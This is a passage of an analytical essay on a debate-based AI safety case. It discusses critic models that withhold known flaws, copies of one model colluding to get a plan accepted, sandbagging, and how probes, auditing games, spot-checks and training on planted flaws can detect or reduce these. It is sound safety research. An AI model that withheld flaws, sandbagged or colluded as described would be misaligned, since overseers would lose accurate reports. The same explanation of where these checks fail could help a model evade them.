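Longer debates sometimes help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, letting the generator reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached without the reply, though their debaters weren't trying to withhold anything. A stronger judge would be the obvious remedy, but debate may no longer add much once the judge is as strong as the critic, as Elasky and colleagues found.

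When a plan has two serious flaws, a critic may lose no reward by reporting only one. Suppose the critic also knows of a weakness in the hospital's computer security. It quotes sections 12 and 241, wins every vote and earns 1. It would still earn 1 if it mentioned the security weakness as well, so it has no incentive from the reward to do so. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict leaves a debater free to choose which true claims to present, and that it can use this choice to pursue another aim without losing. Their mathematical example concerns what a debater reveals to the judge, but a debater has the same freedom over what it leaves out.

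Holding a new debate after each repair would restore the critic's incentive to report the remaining flaws. Once the planners have moved generator B's service, the critic can't win on the power cut again, so it loses the debate if it withholds the security weakness. This works only if the debates continue until the critic reports no more flaws, and its silence then is as hard to interpret as it would have been in the first debate.

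All these incentives depend on the critic raising the withheld flaw at least occasionally, because training can't reward a critique that the critic never writes. The same problem arises in an honest exploration failure, but there the critic hasn't found the flaw. Redwood Research is most pessimistic about cases where a model knows exactly which move to avoid, and much less worried about cases where the model hasn't yet discovered what earns reward. A critic that withholds a flaw it has already found is therefore one of the harder cases.

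### Two copies on opposite sides

Kenton and colleagues used one model as both generator and critic, and updated the same weights on the results of both roles. If that model acts to get its plan accepted, it may lose on purpose as the critic, because it then wins as the generator. The reward still favours reporting the clash, but the two copies can behave alike without exchanging messages. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry that successive runs of their research agent might coordinate simply because they are the same underlying system.

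A copy might also judge the plan too leniently without any such aim. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models judge the same action more leniently when the context implies that they took it themselves. The trainer could reduce this bias by presenting the plan as somebody else's work. The bias also isn't universal. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot and then judged whether each action had succeeded. It passed only 19 of 264 actions that people had marked as failures, the fewest of any critic tested. This result shows that a model can be strict with itself, although judging a robot's movements is very different from reviewing a hospital plan.

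Some sceptics worry about collusion, which would be worse than leniency. In comments on the version of the safety case that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted online, one reader argued that the debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge and the people behind the judge, because winning debates would no longer motivate them if they valued escaping human control more than any reward in the game. Another reader thought the debaters and the judge might all collude.

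Marie Davidsen Buhl replied that she was worried about collusion too, and that exploration guarantees are meant to address it. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw would have received more reward for pointing it out. Evidence that no other strategy would receive much more reward is therefore some evidence against collusion. She added that the proposed ways of getting such evidence might not work.

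Her reply deals with the debaters better than with the judge. If the judge is also colluding, it can vote for the plan even after the critic has quoted both sections. Reporting the clash then earns nothing, so even a perfect search for unclaimed reward would find none. Buhl said the sketch does little to address this. She suggested that similar checks might work on the judge, and that a much less capable judge might be unable to collude in this way. That is plausible, but a less capable judge may also be worse at rewarding a critic that reports a flaw.

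A third commenter objected to how heavily the argument relies on exploration guarantees. In the worst case, the commenter wrote, solving exploration hacking means ensuring that an AI will share anything it knows that people can verify, which may be nearly as hard as aligning it. But the commenter thought that handling some cases, at some levels of ability, seemed very doable. This more modest aim would already be useful for the hospital plan, because the overseers only need the critic to report the serious conflicts in one document.

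### What a transcript leaves out

Some tests can expose hidden knowledge from answers alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes one that neuropsychologists use on people suspected of faking an impairment. Each question has a fixed set of answers, so a person who knows nothing should score about as well as someone guessing. On 100 two-choice questions, guessing would produce a score of 30 or lower only about once in 25,000 tries. Someone who scores that low probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. But small models told to underperform didn't show this pattern, so the test isn't foolproof.

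A debate has no equivalent of a below-chance score, because silence looks the same whether or not the critic noticed the clash. A tester could create one by showing the critic two versions of a plan, one with a planted clash, and asking which is safer. Choosing the dangerous version much more than half the time would be suspicious, but a critic that chose it half the time might still have noticed the clash.

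Better evidence has to come from outside the transcript. The clash might appear in the critic's private reasoning, which the judge doesn't see. A probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, might pick up signs of deception. However, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes behave differently from model to model and carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

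*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can tell sandbagging from honest performance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

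Training on a single correct example of the task did restore the full performance of every sandbagging model, though. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. That ambiguity may not matter much to a judge who only wants the clash reported. If training raises the critic's detection rate from 50% to 80%, its silence becomes stronger evidence that there is no clash, whether it had been hiding clashes or has just learned to find them.

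The tasks had clear correct answers and the sandbagging models all came from one base model, so the method may work less well on a critic that withholds flaws for its own reasons. The method also worked only when the example came from the task on which the model was underperforming.

### Checking for reward left unclaimed

The safety case suggests comparing the critic with a trusted model that gets more attempts, which could supply part of an exploration guarantee. Suppose an older model finds a certain kind of clash in 2% of its attempts at a plan that contains one. Given 100 attempts, it will find the clash about 87% of the time. If a much stronger critic reports such clashes in only half of these plans, the gap needs an explanation. But the comparison only sets a minimum for what the critic should find, and it can't reveal a flaw that the trusted model never finds. Somebody also has to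 pick the real clash out of the 100 attempts, which is easy if the tester planted it and slow if not.

The other check mentioned earlier, training the critic further against a frozen generator, is hard to interpret. The generator's reward may drop because the critic had been sandbagging, but it may also drop because the critic has learned to search better or, with a weak judge, has learned only to bluff, as it did in some runs by Kenton and colleagues. A steady reward doesn't prove the critic is honest, because a critic that withheld the clash before the extra training may go on withholding it. Adding a separately trained critic would make the check more informative.

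Training on known flaws is a more direct approach. In Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt names critics that withhold useful objections as an important case, and recommends training them hard to report flaws that people have planted or already know about. This might not bring out an objection that the critic is confident no person could have found. But if the critic misjudges this and withholds a planted flaw, training can correct it, and the correction might spread to other flaws it was withholding.

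It is unclear how far such corrections generalize. Greenblatt reports that in earlier experiments, training examples usually worked well even on somewhat different tasks. Taylor and colleagues found the opposite with models built to resist detection. It would be safer to plant flaws of every kind that matters, because a critic trained to report clashes between equipment schedules might still fail to report flaws in computer security.

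Greenblatt also suggests using several different AIs and training all of them on the best move that any one finds. The clash would then stay hidden only if every critic left it out. This approach should help most when the critics come from different developers, since copies of one model might all omit the same thing.

### Spot-checking a reviewer

Chunk-by-chunk review guarantees that somebody reads every section, but not that the reader will report a flaw after finding it. The second reviewer of the hospital plan could notice a misplaced decimal point in section 15 and pass the section anyway.

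Checking for that silence takes much less reading than checking for clashes between sections. A person who rereads 30 of the 300 sections, chosen at random, reads 15,000 words. If reviewers have knowingly passed 20 flawed sections, the sample will include at least one of them about 89% of the time. If they have passed only one, the chance is 10%. If only one pair of sections clashes, a checker would have to reread 4,485 pairs, or about 4.5 million words, for the same 10% chance of including it.

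Local flaws are also easier to use in training. People can plant a wrong figure in a section and write down what a good reviewer should report. Redwood Research thinks sandbagging is much easier to remove when good examples exist. A spot-check can be useful without catching every omission, because one flaw that a reviewer clearly should have reported is a reason to recheck everything else it passed.

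A trusted model could do the longer check on pairs. The full-context sweep described earlier involves about the same amount of reading and would cost a few dollars with a cheap model. If the model is good enough to notice the clash over generator B, the sweep would find it even if the critic did not report it. The sweep would help less with the lifts, because a weaker model may not see the problem and the judge would still depend on the stronger critic to report it.
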